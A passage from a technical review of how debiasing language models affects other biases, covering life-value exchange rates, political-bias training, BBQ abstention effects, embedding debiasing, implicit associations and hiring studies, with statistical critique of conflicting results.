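If 10 people from one group have the same utility on the curves as 100 from another, the exchange rate is ten to one. Mazeika and colleagues found that in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

These ratios are easy to misread. When two groups have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$$

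Suppose $b_1 - b_2$ is 1. With a slope of 0.5 the exchange rate is about 7, and with a slope of 0.25 it is about 55. The preference for one group at equal numbers is the same in both cases, but with the lower slope the model's choices depend less on how many people are at stake. A very large exchange rate can therefore reflect insensitivity to numbers as well as a strong preference between groups. Training could also bring the rates closer to one by making the model more responsive to numbers, without changing its preference between groups.

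Phan and colleagues compared every group in a category with one reference group and calculated a distance by averaging the absolute base-10 logarithms of the exchange rates. A distance of 0 means the groups are valued equally, and a distance of 1 means that lives typically differ in value by a factor of ten. The last two columns convert the distances into such factors.

| Category | Reference | Distance before | Distance after | Factor before | Factor after |
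|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 | 15 |

All four distances fell. The original model valued all four non-white groups below white people, and the training brought them much closer to equality. The relative improvement was smallest for public figures, partly because some polarising people still received very low valuations. That category also uses the model as the reference, so its distance partly measures how the model ranks its own wellbeing against that of humans.

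The researchers also report how widely the logarithms vary within each category, counting the reference group as zero, and these figures change how the results for race and religion should be interpreted. If all four non-white groups were the same distance from white people, the standard deviation would be 0.4 times that distance. For the original model, that is 0.63, exactly the published value. The model must therefore have valued Asian, Black, Hispanic and Native American lives almost equally, and well below white lives. This makes the improvement on race close to one large change in how the model treats the word "white", which is weaker evidence than four independent improvements would be.

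For religion, the change was larger than the distances suggest. If Christians, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and Jews were all equally far from atheists, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 before training and 0.11 after it. The published values are 0.28 and 0.12, so the model valued the five religious groups quite differently before training and almost equally after it. Most of the remaining distance is between atheists and everyone else.

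### Had the model really not trained on race and religion?

These results are not strong evidence of carryover, because the training covered more than political side. The researchers used pairs such as Islam and Christianity, atheism and evangelicalism, and Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter for testing. They took the training topics from the Wikipedia list, and their selection instructions give racial justice, gender equality and religious freedom as examples of suitable topics. One sample training prompt asks about the Christian Coalition and another about Nancy Pelosi, so the training also included public figures. The paper does not list all the training topics, so the share about race or religion is unknown.

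The sentiment judge's instructions also describe forms of bias that involve social groups, including giving individuals preferential treatment because of their identity, highlighting some identity groups' grievances over others', and repeatedly casting some demographic groups as heroes or victims and others as villains. A model that learned to avoid these habits had some direct training in treating groups alike.

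Race and religion were thus partly trained attributes. As far as the paper describes it, the training never included a choice between lives. The result shows that rewarding balanced prose can change a model's answers to a very different kind of question, but not that correcting political bias alone would have the same effect. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model without any topics about race or religion and without the parts of the judge's instructions that mention identity groups. Training another copy in the same way on non-political topics would show whether the political content mattered at all.

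The result also comes from a single model with 14 billion parameters, and Phan and colleagues report no exchange rates for gender, age or disability. The topics and the dividing line between left and right are American or Western. The training defines balance by Gemini's synthetic anchors, so any asymmetry in them passes into the trained model. An audit rated 97.6% of the anchor pairs usable, but it checked only whether the two answers leaned in the intended directions and differed clearly. If the left anchors leaned further than the right ones, a response midway between them would be left of centre.

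### What forced choices measure

More fundamentally, the exchange rates themselves are open to doubt. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the original study's country comparison on GPT-4o, using the same countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model preferred some nationalities to others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a "No preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

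This means that an exchange rate of ten to one shouldn't be read as a considered judgement that one life is worth ten others. The forced choices still matter, because a hospital with one bed and two patients can't choose "no preference", and a model that breaks ties in favour of one nationality would do harm there. Phrasing also matters. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the context they are deployed in.

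Evidence also conflicts on whether such preferences guide behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven newer models. The rankings predicted held-out choices very well, with an average accuracy of 98.6% for religion, but the preferences did not work as incentives in behavioural experiments. A model's stated preferences between religious groups can thus be highly consistent yet have little influence on what it does elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that the trained Qwen's more equal exchange rates lead to fairer treatment of job applicants or patients.

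### Training for truthfulness

If political training can affect other attributes, training for some other goal might affect a model's political bias. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined this for truthfulness using reward models, which score text so that developers can train a chatbot to produce more of what scores well. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets that pair true statements or answers with false ones, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

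In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score. The gap usually grew with model size. It also varied by topic in a way that a uniform preference for the left can't explain. Adding the overall effect to the effect for each topic gives left-leaning statements an advantage of 0.23 reward points on labour unions, but gives right-leaning statements an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation.

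Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but this made up at most about 2% of any dataset, and they removed it before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that uses only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, which another language model had generated, but not on the other three datasets, so style is probably not the main cause in those three.

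The experiment can't establish that teaching a model the truth moves it to the left. The underlying language models did not produce reward scores before the training, so there is no earlier political score to compare with the later one. The training may have revealed associations that the models had already learned from the internet, for instance between the style of scientific writing and left-leaning positions on climate. The experiment also lacks a comparison with reward models trained to favour something unrelated to truth, such as brevity. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned left too. The researchers did not train a chatbot with their reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

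### Political lean and the treatment of groups

If a model's political lean is linked to its bias against particular groups, correcting the lean could plausibly affect its bias on other attributes. In the classic study, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on news or Reddit posts from the left or the right, after filtering out hateful material. Most of the political shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved the model from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative).

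The researchers then trained each version to detect hate speech, using the same examples and settings. The versions had similar overall accuracy but differed significantly in how well they detected hate against particular identity groups. Because only the partisan text differed, it must have caused these differences, though not necessarily through its political lean. Left-wing and right-wing sources also differ in which groups they write about, how often, and in what words, and a detector could pick up those patterns without acquiring a political position.

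In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, giving them political personas through prompts instead of retraining them. The personas greatly changed the models' scores on a political questionnaire with the same −10 to +10 range. Gemma 3 12B's economic score, for example, was −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 with a free-market one and −7.42 with a Marxist one. The effects on hate-speech detection were much smaller. Political persona and its wording accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of labelling a text as hateful.

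That average covers all ten target groups, so opposite effects on different groups could cancel out. Debevc and colleagues report results for each group, but only for models without a persona. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scores ranged from 0.57 for hate against women to 0.69 for hate against LGBT+ people. They leave the correlation between political position and performance on each group to a later version of the paper. Their results show that a persona prompt has a modest effect on hate-speech detection overall, but don't confirm or contradict the finding that partisan training data changes which groups a detector protects.

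### Comparing released models

Scores for commercial models can't establish whether correcting political bias changes other biases. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Phan and colleagues found that sentiment consistency fell from 42.6% to 35.4% and helpfulness consistency from 86.8% to 50.8%. By GPT-5.5 they had risen to 38.0% and 76.3%. If OpenAI's system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, showed racial bias rising and falling over the same releases, the two biases might be connected, or a change in refusal policy might have affected both. Developers alter the training data, the preference training and the safety rules between releases, often all at once. To isolate the effect of the political correction, researchers would need to take two copies of one model that differ only in that correction and test them on attributes it left out.

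## The view that training changes answers more than bias

The third view of spillover is that many reported cases of carryover and relocation are changes in how a model answers, while its stereotypes stay much the same. Debiasing often teaches a model new answering habits, such as refusing, hedging or keeping to the required format, which can raise its score on one test and lower it on another. In Paraschou and colleagues' study, for instance, Mistral gave valid answers to 3,822 of the 3,847 training questions after training against gender bias, up from 3,441. When Phan and colleagues trained a model against political bias, they rewarded substantive answers to keep it from hedging on everything.

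### One habit, opposite results

Suppose researchers train a model against gender bias and then test it on 100 ambiguous and 100 disambiguated questions about religion. The right answer fits the stereotype in half of the disambiguated questions and goes against it in the other half. The training's only effect is that the model now answers "unknown" in a third of the cases where it used to name a person, regardless of the question or which person it used to name.

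| | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Disambiguated, before | Disambiguated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Names the person who fits the stereotype | 45 | 30 | 54 | 36 |
| Names the other person | 15 | 10 | 36 | 24 |
| Correct answers | 40 | 60 | 81 | 54 |
| BBQ bias score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After the gender training, the model's preference between the two people is the same as before. When it names somebody, it still picks the one who fits the stereotype 75% of the time on ambiguous questions and 60% on disambiguated ones. A researcher who used only the ambiguous questions would see accuracy rise by 20 points and the bias score fall by a third, and would report carryover from gender to religion. One who looked only at accuracy on the disambiguated questions would see it fall by 27 points and might conclude that the gender training had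 done harm.

If the training had instead made the model more likely to name people, the "before" and "after" columns would be swapped. Accuracy would rise on the disambiguated questions and fall on the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous bias score would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, which would look as if bias had moved from gender to religion. This effect may partly explain the decline on physical appearance after gender training.

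The disambiguated bias score stays at 0.20 because it leaves out "unknown" answers. Researchers who also report the share of "unknown" answers can therefore distinguish a change in how often the model answers "unknown" from a change in which group it favours. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that no single score on BBQ can separate a preference for one group from overconfidence.

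### How much of the improvement is "unknown"?

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Beyond Bias Scores*, using models whose activations they had edited. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers to BBQ questions, then removed the resulting direction from its activations while it answered new questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories (BBQ's nine attributes and two combinations of them), but the score on disambiguated questions fell in only eight. For religion, the disambiguated score rose from 0.017 to 0.075.

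The edit did not make the model more careful about evidence. Across six categories, 23.1% of answers to ambiguous questions changed to "unknown", but so did 20.8% of answers to disambiguated questions, where "unknown" is wrong. The shift was largest for religion, at 79.6% of ambiguous and 83.2% of disambiguated answers. Accuracy on disambiguated questions about religion fell from an already low 48.4% to 8.4%.

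But the extra "unknown" answers explain only part of the fall in the ambiguous bias score. Dividing that score by the share of questions on which the model names someone shows how strongly the answers that name someone lean towards the stereotype. On socioeconomic status, Qwen named someone on 89.2% of questions before the edit and 54.2% after it. If the lean had stayed the same, the score would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.23. It fell to 0.02 because the lean also dropped, from 0.42 to 0.04. The lean weakened in all eleven categories except religion.

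A weaker lean doesn't necessarily mean the model is fairer, either. At the same strength, the edit raised Qwen's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 11.6 to 101.3 in one comparison. Damage this severe can itself move a bias score, such as StereoSet's, closer to neutral.

Li and colleagues call this setting a stress test. The change in how often models answered made up more than half of the total change in only 17% of 99 configurations. Llama 3.2 3B is a counterexample to the view that training changes answers more than bias. Its share of "unknown" answers hardly changed in five of the six categories tested, while its disambiguated bias score fell in all six. Whether a correction changes how often a model answers or how biased its answers are depends on the model as well as the method, so researchers have to measure both each time.

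Prompts can have the same effect as edits. When the researchers instructed Qwen to abstain, its "unknown" answers to questions about age rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and its stereotyped answers fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. Answering less often would account for about 11 points of that 20-point drop, and the rest reflects a weaker lean toward stereotypes. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes many improvements on BBQ to evasive answers. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), debiasing prompts raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on disambiguated ones.

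A test's design can produce such habits even without debiasing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "unknown" to the options makes models abstain on questions that have an answer. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three models on the same material with fixed options, rating scales and free text. The format changed the measured bias enough to reverse some rankings, partly because models refuse in free text. A spillover found in one format may therefore not appear in another.

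### Word embeddings

The suspicion that debiasing hides bias predates chatbots. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two well-known ways of removing gender bias from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction from the vectors of all words that aren't gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues had trained new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can drop. Both groups measured success by how little of the gender direction remained in the vectors of words such as "nurse".

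A word's position relative to other words can still reveal its old association. If $u$ and $w$ are the vectors of two words and $v$ is the gender direction, removing $v$ from both changes their similarity to

$$u' \cdot w' = u \cdot w - (u \cdot v)(w \cdot v)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. Removing that direction lowers their similarity only to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

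Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | Zhao and colleagues: before | After |
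|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These figures show that the information survived, but not that a system built on the embeddings would use it. Some of the clustering probably reflects topic. The most female-biased words include "breastfeeding" and "bra", the most male-biased include "teammates" and "rookie", and an algorithm could separate maternity and clothing from sport without relying on any stereotype. Still, if a company trained a résumé classifier on data in which most past hires were men, the classifier could learn to prefer words from the male cluster, even though no single word is associated with "he".

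### Passing the explicit test

Researchers can ask a chatbot about a stereotype directly and compare its answer with what it does when the stereotype is only implied. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard tests. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

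They then gave it and seven other models from 2023 and 2024 a task adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. The models had no reaction times to measure, so they had to write one of two group labels after each word in a list. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words, such as "lovely", to "white" and all eight negative ones, such as "awful", to "black".

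The score adds up how consistently each label goes with its stereotyped words:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

Here $N(a, X_b)$ is the number of words stereotypically linked to group $b$ that the model assigned to group $a$. A score of 0 is neutral, and 1 is the maximum. In a run on school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities to "boy", so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Averaged over the eight models, the scores showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

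In a second test, a model wrote profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, and then recommended which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. These decisions also disadvantaged the marginalised group on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. Refusals did not prevent the bias, since the models refused only about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word lists. GPT-4 was much less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science.

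GPT-4's associations also predicted its decisions. An increase of one unit in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. However, the researchers put both tasks in one prompt, so a model that had just linked Julia with weddings may simply have made a matching decision. Both tests also force a choice. A model with no preference should split its choices evenly, but even a slight preference can decide every choice, so a high score shows a consistent association but not necessarily a strong one.

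Psychologists dispute what the human test measures, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that implicit associations can come from statistical regularities in language. It also reports that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these biases. Still, a score of 98% on ambiguous BBQ questions evidently doesn't guarantee equal treatment elsewhere, and *Silenced Biases* (2025) warns that refusals in general can make a model look fair when it isn't.

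### When a model doesn't recognise race

Bai and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether training changed the associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a base model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

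| Prompt | Biased answers, base model | Biased answers, aligned model | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the bias on one test and greatly increased it on the other. Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model avoids racial stereotypes when it detects that race is involved, but tends to treat "black" and "white" in a word list as colours. Two variations support this. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the share of biased answers was 93.6%, about the same as before. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, it fell to 38.5%, so the model leaned in favour of Black names.

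The researchers also copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's activations for "black" and "white" into a prompt asking whether a word refers to race or colour. Activations from the word lists shifted the aligned model towards "color" almost exactly as much as activations from prompts explicitly about colour did. The base model leaned slightly towards "race".

If the model is biased because it fails to recognise race, making it recognise race should reduce the bias. Replacing the activations for the two words with ones from a sentence about race cut implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms cut it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning also reduced biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 31.1%, but the share of responses that gave no clear answer rose from 0.7% to 16.8%, so some of that reduction may again be evasion. Training only the early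 layers worked better on BBQ, with 26.4% biased answers and 3.7% without a clear answer.

The study's weakness is that it relies on the ambiguity of the word "black". Revolvers are often black, and the word has many negative uses in English that have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. On a stricter definition, the aligned model became more biased about a colour, and it favoured Black people when the test used names. The researchers also tested their explanation in the 8B model, which accepted explicit stereotypes in 61.1% of cases and so lacked the contrast they were trying to explain. The results do show that a model applies a learned rule against stereotyping only when it recognises that the rule is relevant. If models recognise this more readily in questions about religion than in questions about looks,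 for example, training could spill over unevenly without moving any bias from one attribute to another.

### Overcorrection in hiring

The lean towards Black names also appears in hiring studies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had identical qualifications but different names. There were 24,024 pairs for race and 48,048 for gender. The table's figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means that the model favoured white or male applicants.

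| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | favours women or no gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male applicants. Nine significantly favoured Black applicants and ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation is a single model, and developers changed far more than their debiasing methods between releases.

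Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, better isolate the effect of training by comparing ten pairs of base and aligned models. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations, and the résumés explicitly stated gender, race and disability. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic and qualification changed the log odds of selection. The table gives these effects as percentage changes in the odds, calculated from the published differences.

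| Characteristic | Base models | Aligned models | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | 5.0 |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.0% | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.4% | 2.5 |
| Qualifications | | | 3.4 to 4.5 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. Base models chose almost at random, and alignment made their choices far more consistent. If a model's priorities stayed the same but its choices became four times as consistent, every weight in this kind of analysis would quadruple, including those on gender, race and disability. Much of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore come from models learning to do the task. Relative to qualifications, gender and race came to matter somewhat more, and disability somewhat less. A disabled applicant is still worse off than with the base models, because the aligned models reject disabled candidates more consistently.

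The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so alignment strengthened an existing preference rather than reversing one. These models have overcorrected only in comparison with human employers. Field experiments that Wang and colleagues cite found that employers respond positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to white applicants.

Models often favour women, but not always. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and four of five models significantly favoured female names in a Japanese setting in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). But when *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) made models choose between an equally qualified man and woman, the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. GPT-4's tendency to recommend Black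 candidates for secretarial jobs also shows that one model can favour a group in one kind of decision while another model, or even the same one, disadvantages that group in a different kind.

### Is overcorrection a kind of relocation?

The bias has in a sense moved, because white applicants now lose callbacks that Black applicants used to lose. But it is still a bias on race. In image classifiers, bias relocates when the model relies on another shortcut that wasn't corrected, and that mechanism has no obvious part here. A simpler explanation is that training pushed too far in the intended direction. The amount of bias also doesn't stay constant. Across three OpenAI models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white applicants to 0.61 in favour of Black applicants, and then to almost zero.

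Disability is a better example of possible relocation in the strict sense, since the penalty for disabled candidates grew while women and Black candidates gained. Wang and colleagues found that the safety data used to align one model family, Olmo 3, contained 34% less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% less than for Black people. Neglect of disability in the training data would explain the difference without any transfer of bias between attributes. Alignment also trained the models on many things at once, so the experiment can't show that correcting for race or gender caused the larger disability penalty.

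Favouring a disadvantaged group may not help it. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) found that models were more willing to assist disadvantaged users with unlawful requests, which could get those users into trouble.

### When changed answers are enough

Defenders of debiasing can reply that people encounter a model's answers, not its internal associations. If a model answers "unknown" to BBQ's question about the greedy dinner guest, it doesn't call the Jewish guest greedy, whatever associations remain inside it. In the invented example with 200 questions, stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions fell from 45 to 30, which is an improvement for the people concerned even though the model's preference didn't change.

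The reply is enough when a model's job resembles the test and the model can decline to answer without causing much trouble. It doesn't work for a résumé screener, which has to reject somebody, or for a company that reuses a model's internal vectors to train another system. It also fails when a change in the prompt brings the bias back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding company names, descriptions of workplace culture and demands such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. All the models they tested favoured Black and female candidates.

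Karvonen and Marks then removed directions correlated with race and gender from the models' activations. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, even though the directions came from simple synthetic data. Sun and colleagues had instead reduced bias by making race more prominent inside the model. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Removing information about race makes a hiring model fairer if it would otherwise use that information to judge applicants, but a model that avoids stereotypes only when it detects race needs the information.

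## Why similar experiments reach opposite conclusions

Three studies trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender alone and then tested it on other attributes. Paraschou et al. found that the model became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, disability and sexual orientation, while Xu et al. and Raj et al. found that bias on other attributes generally fell. Because all three used the same model, the different results must come from how the researchers trained or tested it.

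| | Paraschou and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Raj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3,847 BBQ questions, split into 7,694 pairs | 993 StereoSet examples | 500 synthetic examples of debiasing techniques, plus 100 general instructions |
| Method | DPO, one pass | DPO or supervised fine-tuning, 20 passes | Supervised fine-tuning, three passes |
| Models | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
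| Answer format | A letter for one of three options, including "unknown" | Free text, after a prompt that offers two people | Probabilities of fixed answers or sentences |
| Measure | Accuracy | Share of answers that don't follow the stereotype | Distance from neutral, averaged over techniques and tests |
| Ambiguous questions reported separately? | Yes | It used no others | No |

### Where the results conflict

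Raj and colleagues' result is compatible with the decline on physical appearance, because they average the scores on BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions, which could hide a loss on one kind. When they trained Llama on all nine attributes, for instance, its bias grew by 0.31 points on ambiguous questions and shrank by 1.76 on disambiguated ones, an average improvement of about 0.7. Paraschou and colleagues also found improvements on every attribute when they combined the two kinds of questions.

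The real conflict is between the other two studies, which both used DPO and both report results for ambiguous BBQ questions. Which study found harm and which found benefits depends on the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the conflict is reversed. Paraschou and colleagues' training made Qwen more accurate on ambiguous questions about most untrained attributes, while almost all of Xu and colleagues' training runs made it less accurate.

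The answer format is a likely cause of the disagreement. Before any training, when "unknown" was one of the options, Qwen correctly chose it for 69% to 99% of ambiguous questions, depending on the attribute. When Xu and colleagues offered only the two people and told it to choose one, it declined 11% of the time. The first format tests whether a model picks the right option, while the second tests whether it resists an instruction to pick somebody. Training that made a model follow instructions more closely could therefore improve its score on the first test and lower it on the second. Neither study tested its trained models in both formats.

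The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Xu and colleagues recalculated their scores with BBQ's own weighting, which gives "unknown" half the credit of an anti-stereotyped answer instead of equal credit. They conclude that their main findings hold either way, but some individual results change direction. Supervised fine-tuning on all four StereoSet attributes lowered Qwen3 8B's Bias-Free Score from 50.3 to 40.3, while its BBQ bias score on the same answers improved from 0.24 to 0.21. DPO on all four attributes raised Llama's Bias-Free Score by 6 points but left its BBQ bias score at 0.20.

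The measure alone probably doesn't explain the decline on physical appearance, though. Llama's error rate on those questions rose from 42.4% to 56.7%. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the original Llama, 63% of the errors followed the stereotype. If that share stayed the same, the Bias-Free Score would also have fallen, by about 9 points. It would have risen only if the share had dropped below 47%.

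The studies used different training data, and neither tested whether that difference affected the results. Paraschou and colleagues trained on the same kind of question as in their test, with examples showing both when to answer "unknown" and when to name someone, while the StereoSet examples showed neither. The amount of training also differed. Xu and colleagues trained their models on each of their 993 examples up to 20 times.

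Researchers have tested a few of the other differences. Xu and colleagues found that gender training spread further with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but this can't explain a conflict between two DPO experiments. When Raj and colleagues trained Llama on examples about all nine attributes, varying the size and scaling of the small set of weights they trained changed its average bias by only 0.73 points. A more direct test would be to run the gender-trained Llama from each study on the other study's test. If the two models behaved alike on the same test, the disagreement would come from the tests; otherwise it would come from the training.

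### How large a shift has to be

Small test sets make large shifts easy to produce by accident. If a model chooses the stereotyped option on $p$ percent of $n$ questions, the standard error of that percentage is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(100-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the StereoSet questions that Chand and colleagues used. The last column shows how much one changed answer moves the combined ICAT score of a model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score above 50.

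| Attribute | Questions | One answer, in points of stereotype score | Standard error near 50 | One answer, in points of ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 242 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Profession | 827 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Race | 976 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

On 78 questions, a model with no preference between religious stereotypes and anti-stereotypes would often choose the stereotype 39% to 61% of the time by chance. Changing two answers would move its ICAT score on religion by more than 3.20 points, the largest average loss that Chand and colleagues highlight.

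These standard errors describe how well one score would generalize to other questions of the same kind. A comparison before and after training uses the same questions twice, so its reliability depends on how many answers change. Suppose training against gender bias raises a model's stereotype score on religion by six questions out of 78, or 7.7 points. If six answers changed, all towards the stereotype, chance would produce six changes in the same direction about 3% of the time. If 40 answers changed, 23 towards the stereotype and 17 away from it, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 43% of the time. Both cases give the same scores before and after training, so readers can't judge the shift without knowing how many answers changed.

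In Paraschou and colleagues' results, Qwen lost a net 19 correct answers out of 788 on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, a decline of only 2.4 points. They report a p-value below 0.001, which is possible only if at most 33 answers changed and at most seven of those improved. Llama declined more on disability, by 4 points, but the evidence for that decline is weaker because many of the changed answers improved.

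Even these p-values are probably too small. The test treats every question as independent, but BBQ produces many similar questions from each hand-written template. If training changes how a model responds to one template, dozens of answers may flip together. Researchers could allow for this by resampling whole templates instead of single questions.

The evidence for carryover is even less certain. Raj and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling questions, keeping each question's results before and after training paired. They did this only for models trained on all nine attributes, not for the gender-only experiment. Xu and colleagues ran each model once per question and also give no confidence intervals for gender-only training.

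### Could the deteriorations be noise?

Chand and colleagues tested untrained attributes 480 times and found 151 significant deteriorations. If the interventions had no effect, a valid test at the 5% level would produce about 24 significant results by chance, 12 improvements and 12 deteriorations. By the same reasoning, chance would account for about four of the 33 significant improvements on target attributes.

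If the tests were valid, the difference between 12 and 151 is too large to be noise. But the paper describes t-tests only for averages over 40 runs and doesn't explain how the researchers judged a single result significant. Because an ICAT score isn't a simple percentage, a test for flipped answers doesn't apply to it directly, so they would have needed a method such as resampling the questions. A test that didn't pair each question's before and after answers would usually find too few significant changes, so a mistake in the method wouldn't necessarily have exaggerated the harm.

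The 480 results aren't independent either. They come from ten models and one set of questions, and two of the four methods remove the same direction from a model's activations. This makes false alarms more likely to cluster, though it doesn't change their expected number. The t-tests have a similar weakness, because they treat the 40 combinations of model and method as independent observations.

### Two controls

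To show that gender training moved bias to religion, researchers must show both that gender bias fell and that results on religion got significantly worse. Paraschou and colleagues report no bias score, but their accuracy figures limit how large it could have been after training, because BBQ's bias score on ambiguous questions can't exceed the error rate. Mistral's accuracy on the held-out ambiguous gender questions rose from 88.6% to 99.4%, so its final bias score was at most 0.006. Llama's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 89.4%, so its final score was at most about 0.11. The scores before training are unknown, so these limits don't prove that the bias fell.

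Qwen is different because it had almost no room to improve on ambiguous gender questions, getting only three of 480 wrong before training and none afterwards. Its 19 additional errors about physical appearance therefore can't be gender bias that moved from one set of ambiguous questions to another. Qwen's accuracy on disambiguated gender questions did rise from 88.8% to 96.9%, but this may be because it became more likely to name someone. This supports the explanation that the training changed its answering habits.

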